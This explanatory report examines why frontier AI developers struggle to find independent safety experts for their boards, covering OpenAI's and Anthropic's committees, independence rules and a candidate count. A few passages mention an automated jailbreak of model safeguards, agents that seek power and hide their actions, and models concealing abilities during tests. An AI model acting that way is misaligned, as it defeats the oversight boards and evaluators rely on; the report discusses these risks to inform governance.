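# The shortage of independent AI safety experts to serve as company directors

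## What a safety expert does on an AI company's board, and what counts as independent

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each answers to a board of directors (for Google DeepMind, the board of its parent company, Alphabet), a small group that oversees the company and can overrule its managers. Some of a board's decisions depend on technical evidence about whether a model is dangerous and whether its safeguards work. A safety expert is a person who can judge that evidence first-hand. An independent director is a board member without ties that could sway their judgment. People who fit both descriptions are scarce because many safety experts work for a developer, own shares in one, or rely on one for research funding.

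### What a board decides

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages a corporation's business or directs those who do. In practice, directors leave daily work to managers and keep a few large decisions. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists such decisions, including hiring and firing senior managers, approving budgets and pay, and guiding strategic choices such as a sale of the company. Each director normally has one vote, and a majority of those present decides.

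The power to dismiss a chief executive is the strongest of these, but it has practical limits. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to resign. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. Both companies are public benefit corporations, a legal form that widens what directors must weigh. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's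 long-term benefit. Voting to delay a profitable release for safety reasons can therefore be consistent with an Anthropic director's duties.

A committee is a group of directors that the board gives a defined task. It can exercise the full board's powers within limits set by the board or the bylaws (the company's internal rules), and Delaware law allows a committee of one director. The board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a safety and risk committee. Neither Delaware's corporation law nor Nasdaq's rules require a safety committee. Fan and Nguyen want legislators to require one at AI startups.

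### Directors, executives, trustees, observers and advisers

An executive runs the company day to day. One person can be both an executive and a director. For example, Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and sits on its board.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sits a level above the board. Its trustees hold no shares in the company and elect four of its seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. With rare exceptions, trustees do not vote on the company's business themselves. They also have weaker access to information than directors do. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust's original terms as the company's outside lawyers, describe those terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees could request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company could refuse on grounds such as customer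 confidentiality or clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

An observer attends board meetings but has no vote. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is an observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company and a full director of the nonprofit foundation that controls it. An outside adviser, whether a person or an organisation, informs the board and has neither a vote nor a director's duties.

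A director has a vote and a legal right to see the company's records. Delaware law allows any director to examine them for a purpose reasonably related to the position. If the company objects, it must prove to a court that the purpose is improper.

### Decisions that need safety knowledge

The most visible of these decisions is whether to release a model. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides. The safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. That power is useful only if committee members can recognise when a model that has passed every formal check is still too dangerous, which they can't do by comparing scores with thresholds.

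A board may also have to accept or reject a risk report, in which a developer sets out a model's dangers, its safeguards and the case for going ahead. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated officer normally judge whether the assessment is adequate. But Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report when the case for proceeding rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk other AI systems already pose. A director weighing that argument has to know how dangerous competing models are, and people who know this well have often learned it by working for a competitor.

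Halting a training run is harder still, because it means stopping work on a product that nobody outside the company has seen. Tests partway through training can reveal abilities the developer did not plan for, and a company may use a model internally long before it sells access. Stopping also costs money immediately, because the company keeps paying for computing capacity. Sharma advises boards to decide in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who may override it. He also advises them to have the finance chief model a 90-day delay. Any competent director can read the financial model, but specifying the evidence that should trigger a pause takes someone who understands what the tests measure.

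Suppose that, according to a risk report, a new model completed 2 of 20 simulated break-ins to computer networks, and company policy requires extra safeguards at 5. A director without safety knowledge can confirm that the test took place, that 2 is less than 5 and that the right people signed. A safety expert would also ask how many tries the model had at each task. If it had only one, with a 10% chance of success per try, then with ten independent tries it would succeed at least once on about 65% of the tasks (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), or 13 of the 20. A real attacker can try ten times, so the report's figure is accurate but badly understates the danger.

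Directors who cannot spot such a problem depend on the staff who wrote the report, and the right to inspect records is little help if they do not know which records to request. Those staff may in turn depend on the chief executive. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined OpenAI's arrangements at the time. The chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and the board relied on that group and the testing team that reported to it to learn of any danger.

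Boards also face little legal pressure to fix this. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from company staff, or from outside experts the company chose with reasonable care. A director who accepted the break-in figure in good faith would probably face no liability for doing so.

### Three senses of independence

A director is independent of management if they have no job, pay or close relationship at the company that they would put at risk by opposing its executives. A director who is not independent may approve a release without proper scrutiny. Independence also depends on who can remove the director. OpenAI's foundation can remove every director of the commercial company. At Anthropic, the trust can remove the directors it elects, while the co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes for the remaining seats.

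A director is independent of rival developers if he or she has no job or contract with a competitor and owns no shares in one. A director with shares in a rival might profit when the company delays a model, and would also see confidential plans that could help the rival. Even if that director votes for a delay on the merits, colleagues have reason to doubt the motive.

Financial ties to funders are the easiest to overlook. A director is independent of funders if their salary, grants and institute do not depend on money whose value rises and falls with an AI developer's fortunes. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, holds 26% of OpenAI's commercial company. A researcher who lives on grants from a body in that position would not work for the company, but voting to halt a major release could shrink the fund that pays for their research. If the funder's wealth were in a competitor's shares, the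 researcher would instead have a financial incentive to vote for the halt.

Companies tend to use "independent" more narrowly. When Anthropic introduced Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee, it called its trustees independent of its management and investors, in that they hold no Anthropic equity, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Someone who owns shares in OpenAI could meet all of these conditions.

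### What the legal tests cover

Anthropic chose the Nasdaq stock exchange for its shares, and Nasdaq's Rule 5605 requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. The board itself must find that a director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. The rule also names ties that rule out such a finding, most of them with a look-back of three years:

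- employment at the company;
- more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve months, apart from fees for board service, whether the money went to the director or a family member;
- a family member who is or was one of its executive officers;
- a position, held by the director or a family member, as partner, controlling shareholder or executive officer of an organisation that trades with the company on a large scale (payments above $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is more);
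- a post, for either of them, as executive officer of another firm whose pay committee includes one of the company's executives;
- a partnership in the company's outside audit firm, or past work there on the company's audit.

Every item on the list concerns a link to the company itself. A job at a competitor is not included, though a board could decide that it interferes with a nominee's judgment. Nasdaq does not treat share ownership alone as a bar to independence either.

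Controlled companies, in which one person, group or firm holds more than half the votes for directors, need not have a majority of independent directors or meet the independence requirements for setting executives' pay and nominating directors. Their audit committees must still be independent. Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company, a status that allows it to use these exemptions but does not require it to. Even a company that follows the full rule may put executives on its safety committee, and the rule does not apply to companies without listed shares.

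Delaware law judges whether a director is disinterested one act or transaction at a time. Section 144 of its corporation law shields directors from lawsuits over a deal in which one of them has a conflict if informed, disinterested directors approve the deal, disinterested stockholders approve it, or its terms are fair. A disinterested director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. An interest or relationship is material if one would reasonably expect it to impair the director's objectivity.

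Until 2025, courts alone decided who met that standard at a public company, according to *New Day, New Rules* (2026), a guide by the law firm Skadden. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), in force since March of that year, added a presumption that remains in the current code. If a listed company's board finds that a director satisfies the exchange's independence criteria, such as Nasdaq's incomplete list, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which they are not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption.

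As written, Delaware's definitions are broader than Nasdaq's. They cover family, financial, professional and employment relationships of any kind, so a salary from a rival could count if the rival stands to gain. A benefit that all stockholders share does not count. The section of the law containing these definitions mainly concerns dealings between the company and its directors, its controlling stockholders, or firms in which its directors have an interest. It would cover a computing contract with a rival in which a director owns shares, but a decision to delay a model usually has no such counterparty. The general duty of loyalty still applies to that decision, though someone would have to sue to enforce it.

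| Candidate's tie | Nasdaq Rule 5605 | Delaware section 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at the company | Disqualifies | No presumption of disinterest; a court looks at the particular deal |
| Shares in the company | No bar by themselves | Gains shared with all stockholders do not count |
| Staff job at a rival, or shares in one | Not listed; left to the board's opinion | Counts only if material to a particular deal, against a presumption of disinterest |
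| Research grant from a funder with a stake | Not listed; left to the board's opinion | As for a rival |

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, forbids the same person to serve as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. It does not apply to a rival's staff researcher, small shareholder or grant recipient. Delaware law lets companies add their own qualifications for directors in their charter or bylaws. An AI developer could use this to reserve a seat for a safety expert or exclude anyone who owns a competitor's shares.

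### The argument in premises

The claim that there is a shortage rests on three premises:

1. The seat needs a safety expert.
2. The seat needs a person who is independent of management, of rival developers and of funders with a stake.
3. Few people are both, and willing to serve.

If all three hold, most frontier developers must give up some expertise, give up some independence, or leave the seat empty.

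Directors may not need safety expertise if capable generalists can oversee safety well enough, alone or with help. The sections on directors without safety expertise and on outside advisers examine that possibility. Requiring full independence is too strict if a board can accept some ties, or if ties weaken with time. The sections on checking a candidate's ties, managing conflicts and waiting periods cover those questions. The section on the candidate pool estimates how many qualified people there are. Before those sections, the report describes the choices OpenAI and Anthropic made when they had to fill seats of this kind.

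## How OpenAI and Anthropic have filled their safety committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee includes two AI safety researchers, Zico Kolter, who chairs it, and Paul Christiano. Both have ties that anyone appointing them to the committee would need to examine. Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members when the company filed to go public in October 2026, the chief executive of a drug company and a former White House official. Neither has a background in AI safety. Another seat on Anthropic's board, which could have gone to a safety expert, stayed empty for months.

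### Zico Kolter at OpenAI

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, were among the directors who left OpenAI's board after Altman's return in November 2023. The board then had no AI researcher for about nine months, until OpenAI appointed Kolter, who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, on 8 August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). The company said it wanted expertise in AI safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

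Kolter's research bears directly on release decisions. He developed early methods for building models with guaranteed robustness, meaning that small changes to an input provably cannot change the model's answer. In 2023 his team found a way to bypass the safeguards of large language models automatically, using a program that searches for text to add to a forbidden request so that the model complies. A director with that background knows that a model can refuse every dangerous request in a company's own tests and still fail against an automated attack, and he can ask whether the company tried one.

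When Kolter arrived, the committee's members included Altman, whose decisions it had to review. Altman left in September 2024, and Kolter, now the only AI researcher on the committee, became its chair. The other members at that point were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive.

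When he was appointed, Kolter was also Chief Expert at Bosch, the German engineering group, and Chief Technical Advisor at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. Bosch probably has little to gain from the timing of an OpenAI release. The Gray Swan role could more easily create a conflict of interest, because frontier developers are natural customers for such a firm. If OpenAI hired Gray Swan to test a model, Kolter might have to judge evidence that his own firm had produced. The firm could also come to depend on OpenAI's competitors for part of its income.

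OpenAI disclosed both roles when it announced Kolter's appointment, but mentioned no recusal or other arrangement for handling them. Anyone assessing the appointment would need to know whether he still holds them, whether he owns shares in Gray Swan, and who takes his place when the committee considers the company's work.

### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it converted its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it accepted conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for their agreement not to oppose the change.

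According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general explicitly gives the safety committee the power to halt a release and require changes to safety procedures. The agreements also separate the committee's chair, Kolter, from the commercial business. He serves only on the foundation's board, although the memorandum lets him observe the commercial board's meetings and see the safety information it receives.

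The separation matters because the commercial company's directors must weigh stockholders' interests, while the foundation, a charity, has none. If Kolter sat on both boards, he might have to decide whether to halt a release shortly after approving a budget that relied on revenue from that release.

Ellen Aprill, who studies tax law and nonprofits at the University of California, Los Angeles, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Bret Taylor chairs both. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Even Kolter is not fully separate from the commercial company, because the foundation's stake in it gains value when a release succeeds.

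Aprill also warns that outsiders can hardly tell how well OpenAI governs itself, because the law does not require it to publish much. If the committee threatened a halt in private and managers changed their plans, the public might never learn of it. A lack of announced halts is therefore weak evidence that the committee has been passive.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined OpenAI's foundation on 9 September 2026. According to the foundation, he is a director, a member of its Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. Some press reports, such as Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, wrongly put him on both boards. A seat on the commercial board would have given him a vote on that company's business and a duty to weigh its stockholders' interests, which is the position the attorneys general wanted Kolter to avoid.

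Christiano has worked on AI safety in industry, at a nonprofit and in government. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI systems with human interests. In 2023 he became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left the trust in April 2024 to lead AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The foundation's announcement mentions all of these posts except his role as an Anthropic trustee.

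Christiano's career alone cannot show how large the field is, and OpenAI may simply have preferred someone it knew. But his early collaborators are also spread across the industry. An influential 2017 paper on learning from human feedback had six authors, including Christiano, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic) and Shane Legg (a co-founder of DeepMind). A director recruited from this generation of researchers will often have former colleagues in senior posts at rival companies.

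Christiano left OpenAI about five years before he joined the board, so his old job would not disqualify him even under Nasdaq's test for listed companies. Any shares he kept from that job would be a more serious concern, and the foundation's announcement contains no information about his holdings.

The announcement does disclose a recusal. Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, and in that government role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, whichever company built the model. The recusal does not limit his work on OpenAI's committee, but it means the government loses an experienced evaluator.

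The recusal also doesn't address the confidential information Christiano may already have. Government evaluators may see unreleased models and private test results from several developers. Rules on government secrets presumably still bind him, but the foundation announced no procedure for committee discussions where that information would be relevant.

On the day he joined the board, Christiano (2026) published *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, which gives his rough subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI as 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He argues that once AI systems can do all AI research, each improvement produces more and better automated researchers, which can then make the next improvement. He thinks six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the Transformer,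 the nearly decade-old model design that underlies today's language models. Meanwhile, developers train AI agents to obtain as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

Christiano does not believe the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour it can verify from outside. Both points make it harder for OpenAI to present his membership as approval of those practices. The foundation said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions, and Taylor praised Christiano's technical judgment.

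The statement is good evidence that Christiano is willing to disagree with management. Whoever makes the appointment would still have to check his finances and other obligations, because a candid person can also have a conflict of interest.

### Anthropic's committee and board

The members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the October 2026 filing. Narasimhan is a physician and the chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis. Liddell was deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term and, earlier, chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper.

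In announcing Narasimhan's appointment, Anthropic stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, likened that work to the company's task of getting powerful technology to people safely and at scale. The comparison is reasonable, although drug regulators have established methods for judging trials, while AI developers are still working out how to test for dangerous abilities. In appointing Liddell, Anthropic cited his more than 30 years of senior leadership in large, complex organisations.

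The public record does not show whether either man has fewer conflicts of interest than an AI expert would, though outsiders to the field should at least have fewer. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Liddell left Microsoft long ago, so this tie is probably weak unless he still owns shares in the company.

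Narasimhan's company, Novartis, could buy AI services from Anthropic. Under Nasdaq's rule, those purchases would automatically disqualify him as an independent director only if they exceeded 5% of Anthropic's revenue for the year. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, and 5% of that quarter alone is $840 million, so Novartis could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year without automatically disqualifying him. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the trustees who chose Narasimhan have no financial stake in the company, but it did not say the same about Narasimhan.

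Both committee members hold seats that the trust fills. In a breakdown of the board as of 7 October 2026, a pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected each director:

- Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei.
- Preferred shareholders, who are mainly investors from before the listing, had elected Yasmin Razavi.
- The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, as well as Liddell and Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May.

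The vacancy left the trust with three directors out of six instead of a majority. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would have decided if the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it. According to Zinner, the final prospectus preserves the trust's right to four seats out of seven. Whether the trust has filled the fourth seat is worth checking, because appointing a safety expert would considerably change an assessment of the board.

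One member of Anthropic's board, Dario Amodei, can judge safety evidence first-hand. He led research at OpenAI and co-wrote several early papers on AI safety, but he is also the executive whom the board oversees. None of the outside directors on the October list is a safety expert.

The powers of Anthropic's committee are also less clear than those of OpenAI's. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for the company to defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model. Sharma notes that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does require the board to approve one kind of risk report.

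### The trustees who choose the directors

A trust with its own safety expert would be better placed to find one for the board. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it said the trustees had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. By October 2026 it was more cautious, writing in its stock market filing that the trust "is intended to operate as" an independent body with expertise in those fields. The phrase also appears in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed two days before its shares began trading.

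| Trustee | Field | Period on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Security and technology policy; head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Global development; head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Management of charities in the effective altruism movement | 2023 to January 2026 |
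| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Global health; head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 to present |
| Richard Fontaine | National security; head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 to present |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former head of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 to present |
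| Chris Stubbs | Astrophysics; professor at Harvard University | October 2026 to present |

Matheny and Christiano were the founding trustees with the strongest claim to safety expertise, and both left within about eight months of the trust's public announcement. Matheny resigned to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left for a government post that involved evaluating models from companies like Anthropic. The knowledge that qualified each of them for the trust had also earned him a job that was hard to combine with it. Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive, and his seat was still vacant when the company filed its final prospectus.

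Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed the trust's membership shortly before Stubbs joined. Kingston thought it represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but alignment and loss of control over AI less well. Kingston also noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of extinction from superhuman AI. The endorsement suggests that Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but judging a model's test results requires a different kind of knowledge.

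Stubbs brings the trust closer to that knowledge. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he helped to show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and that he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. He has also written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model gives different answers to the same question. Stubbs could probably find statistical weaknesses in a risk report, but detecting whether a model has concealed an ability during a test is a more specialised skill.

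The four directors the trust is known to have elected (Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) all joined the board after Matheny and Christiano had left the trust, and none is a safety expert. The two men might not have chosen differently, and they might have struggled to find an expert willing to serve. But trustees who are not safety experts need help to assess one, and the specialists they can most easily consult work for Anthropic.

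Zinner reports that the trustees of Anthropic's trust serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Anthropic is using its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL. The notice gives a senior executive the chance to comment on the people who will elect most of the board, but not to veto them.

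Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees after a year-long search. Frazier called reliance on so few people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He thought the founders' role in selecting them could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic defends the mix of trustees by pointing to how widely AI will affect the world. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the trust's composition reflected AI's implications for global health, international security and society as a whole. Anthropic linked Fontaine's appointment to AI's growing effect on national security, and Shah said Fontaine's experience would help guide the company as AI became more powerful. When Bernanke was appointed, Daniela Amodei said his judgment would help the company anticipate how AI affects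 workers and economies (Anthropic, 2026).

These are good reasons to have a broad group of trustees, but they do not explain why AI safety, the first field on Anthropic's list, is the only one without a specialist. One of the trust's five positions is vacant, so it could add a safety expert without losing any current members. A shortage of suitable people may explain the gap, but Anthropic does not say so in these announcements.

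Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is an AI safety body at all, and he also questions how much power it has for now. He reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company through their special share, that they and the employees can together overrule the trust, and that control passes to the trust once enough founders have left. If he is right, the gap in the trust's expertise will matter more with time. The founders include experienced AI researchers, so their departure would remove much of the safety knowledge at the top of the company just as the trustees' decisions became harder to override.

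### Other developers' boards

Other large developers have not put a safety specialist on their boards, as far as their directors' public careers show. In 2025 the chair of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, was John Hennessy, a computer scientist known for processor design. Microsoft's directors included Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection and served on OpenAI's board until 2023. Meta's were mostly executives and investors, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, has also drawn its directors mainly from business and investment. Several of these people know computing or the AI industry well, but none had made a career of testing whether AI models are dangerous. These boards also oversee large businesses outside frontier AI, including advertising, cloud computing and rockets, which leaves them less time to question what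 their technical staff report.

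## Counting the people who could serve

A rough calculation suggests that between 4 and 100 people worldwide have the expertise, independence and willingness to serve as a safety director at a frontier developer. The middle estimate is 24. If seven developers wanted two such directors each, they would need 14. Nobody has counted the candidates directly, so the calculation starts from the size of the field and removes people step by step, relying partly on assumptions.

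### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed public count of the field, from September 2025, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work in technical AI safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. A safety director has to judge technical evidence, so the technical group is the better starting point for counting candidates, although some policy specialists could do the job too.

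The count covers organisations that work openly on AI safety. Its author found them through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the number of staff at each from its website. The method misses people who do safety research without using the label, and it leaves out many Chinese groups. Individual entries can also be quite inaccurate. One nonprofit appears twice, and a university centre is listed with 10 people, although one of its members put the true number at about 18.

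Sorting the technical organisations by type of employer gives this approximate split:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 280 | 45% |
| Universities | 130 | 21% |
| Frontier developers | 90 | 14% |
| Other companies | 75 | 12% |
| Government institutes | 50 | 8% |

The figure for frontier developers is almost certainly too low, since it includes only 15 people at OpenAI. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated the leading companies' safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026). Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the number as roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Using Olson's figure raises the total count to about 900 people and the developers' share to about 40%. That may be an overcount, because Olson's tally does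 not define a safety role and could include staff who write policy or moderate content.

The field has grown quickly, as measured by its publications. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers accepted at a set of AI conferences and found 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a rise from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. The growth continued in 2026, when safety papers made up about 8% of those accepted at two of the largest machine-learning conferences.

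Most of the newcomers are too junior for a board. AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, but employers still struggle to find senior researchers who can work without supervision and guide others. Someone who finishes a fellowship this year will need several more years of experience before a developer could sensibly consider them as a director.

### Movement from universities to industry

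Universities are an obvious place to look for independent experts, because a tenured professor does not need a salary from an AI company. But AI researchers have been leaving universities for two decades. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched academic papers to US employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers. Employers outside higher education, which include hospitals and banks as well as AI companies, employed 48% of them in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The share of academics who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s.

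Pay is one likely reason. In 2021 the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million a year, against $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities. Twenty years earlier the figures were $595,000 and $301,000 (all in 2015 dollars).

The researchers who leave academia are mostly young. In 2021 about 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 left, up from 4.4% in 2010. Established professors move less often. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* describes a study by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, which found 211 departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these departures, 149 were for jobs in industry and 62 were to found start-ups. A board recruiting today can therefore still find senior academics, but fewer of their likely successors have stayed.

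Companies also tend to hire the researchers a board would most want. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, 2021) found that researchers whose work had more impact were more likely to move to industry, as were specialists in deep learning, the technique behind today's frontier models. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared researchers who had papers accepted by a leading AI conference with similar researchers who had papers rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. An appointing committee might also first hear of a candidate through a paper at such a conference.

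Experts who move to industry become harder to assess from outside because they publish less. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with others who changed jobs within academia. Three years after the move, those who left were publishing about 64% fewer papers relative to those who stayed in academia.

Working at a university does not guarantee independence either. Since about 2017, AI academics have earned a growing share of their income from second jobs. The employment records omit most consulting contracts, so the true share is probably higher. These studies cover AI researchers in general, and their data end by 2021. Safety researchers may behave differently, especially if they care more about a company's conduct than about its pay.

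### A worked count

The calculation starts with everyone in technical safety work and keeps the share who pass each test. The table shows a low, a middle and a high case.

| Step | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in technical safety work | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Low case from the field count and Olson; others assumed |
| Senior enough | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Assumption, checked against publications |
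| Working outside frontier developers | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.91 | Calculated from Olson's 373 |
| Without shares in a frontier developer | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Assumption |
| Not dependent on interested funders | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Assumption, with partial evidence |
| Willing to serve | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Assumption |
| **Candidates left** | **4** | **24** | **about 100** | |

The low case starts with the 2025 field count, which includes about 540 people outside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The technical field has been growing at about 21% a year, and fifteen months of growth at that rate raises the figure to 680. Adding Olson's 373 brings the total to about 1,050. The middle case roughly doubles that total by assuming that as many people again do safety research in places the count missed. The high case doubles the middle case.

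No one has measured how many of these people are senior enough for a board. The middle case assumes 300, which can be checked against the early publication record. If each of the 34 safety papers from 2020 had five authors, and no one worked on more than one, 170 people wrote them. The assumption of 300 is therefore too high if "senior" means six years of published safety research, but reasonable if it includes people who built their reputations in a neighbouring field.

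Olson's tally includes 373 people who work for frontier developers. If the field has 2,000 people, 81% work elsewhere. In the low case, where the field is smaller, 63% do. The tally leaves out Meta and other developers, so the true shares working elsewhere are probably somewhat lower.

There is no comparable figure for shareholdings, because private individuals rarely have to disclose them. Acknowledgements in research papers provide some evidence about funding. Of about 2,300 safety papers accepted at three major conferences between 2019 and 2026, about 600 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder, and 120 credited Open Philanthropy, the most frequently named charitable funder. This suggests most authors do not depend on the field's specialised funders. But nonprofits employ almost half of the people in the 2025 count, and many of them rely on grants. The next section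 covers whether a particular grant makes someone dependent on an interested party.

The weakest assumption is the share of experts who would agree to serve, which could be well below 20% and probably differs from one developer to another. A director takes on legal duties, has less time for research and may have to stop working with other developers. Some safety researchers would also refuse to be associated with a company whose work they consider dangerous.

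OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might want such directors. Two seats at each of these seven developers would make 14. They could rarely share a director, because the Clayton Act bars a person from serving on the boards of two large competitors. With 24 candidates, the developers could fill the seats only if more than half of the pool accepted an offer from the right company at the right time. With 4, most seats would stay empty or go to people who fail one of the tests. With 100, the developers could find suitable people with some work.

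### Why multiplying the shares can mislead

Multiplying the shares gives the right count only if each share describes the people who passed the earlier tests. Most of the shares above are figures or guesses for the whole field, so the count will be wrong if people who pass one test are more or less likely than others to pass the next.

Senior safety researchers, for example, are probably more likely than others to own shares in a frontier developer, because they have had more time to work at one and early employees often received part of their pay in shares. If 20% of all safety researchers own shares, multiplying 2,000 people by 0.15 for seniority and by 0.8 for not owning shares leaves 240 people. But if 60% of the 300 senior people own shares, only 120 remain, and the middle estimate falls from 24 to 12.

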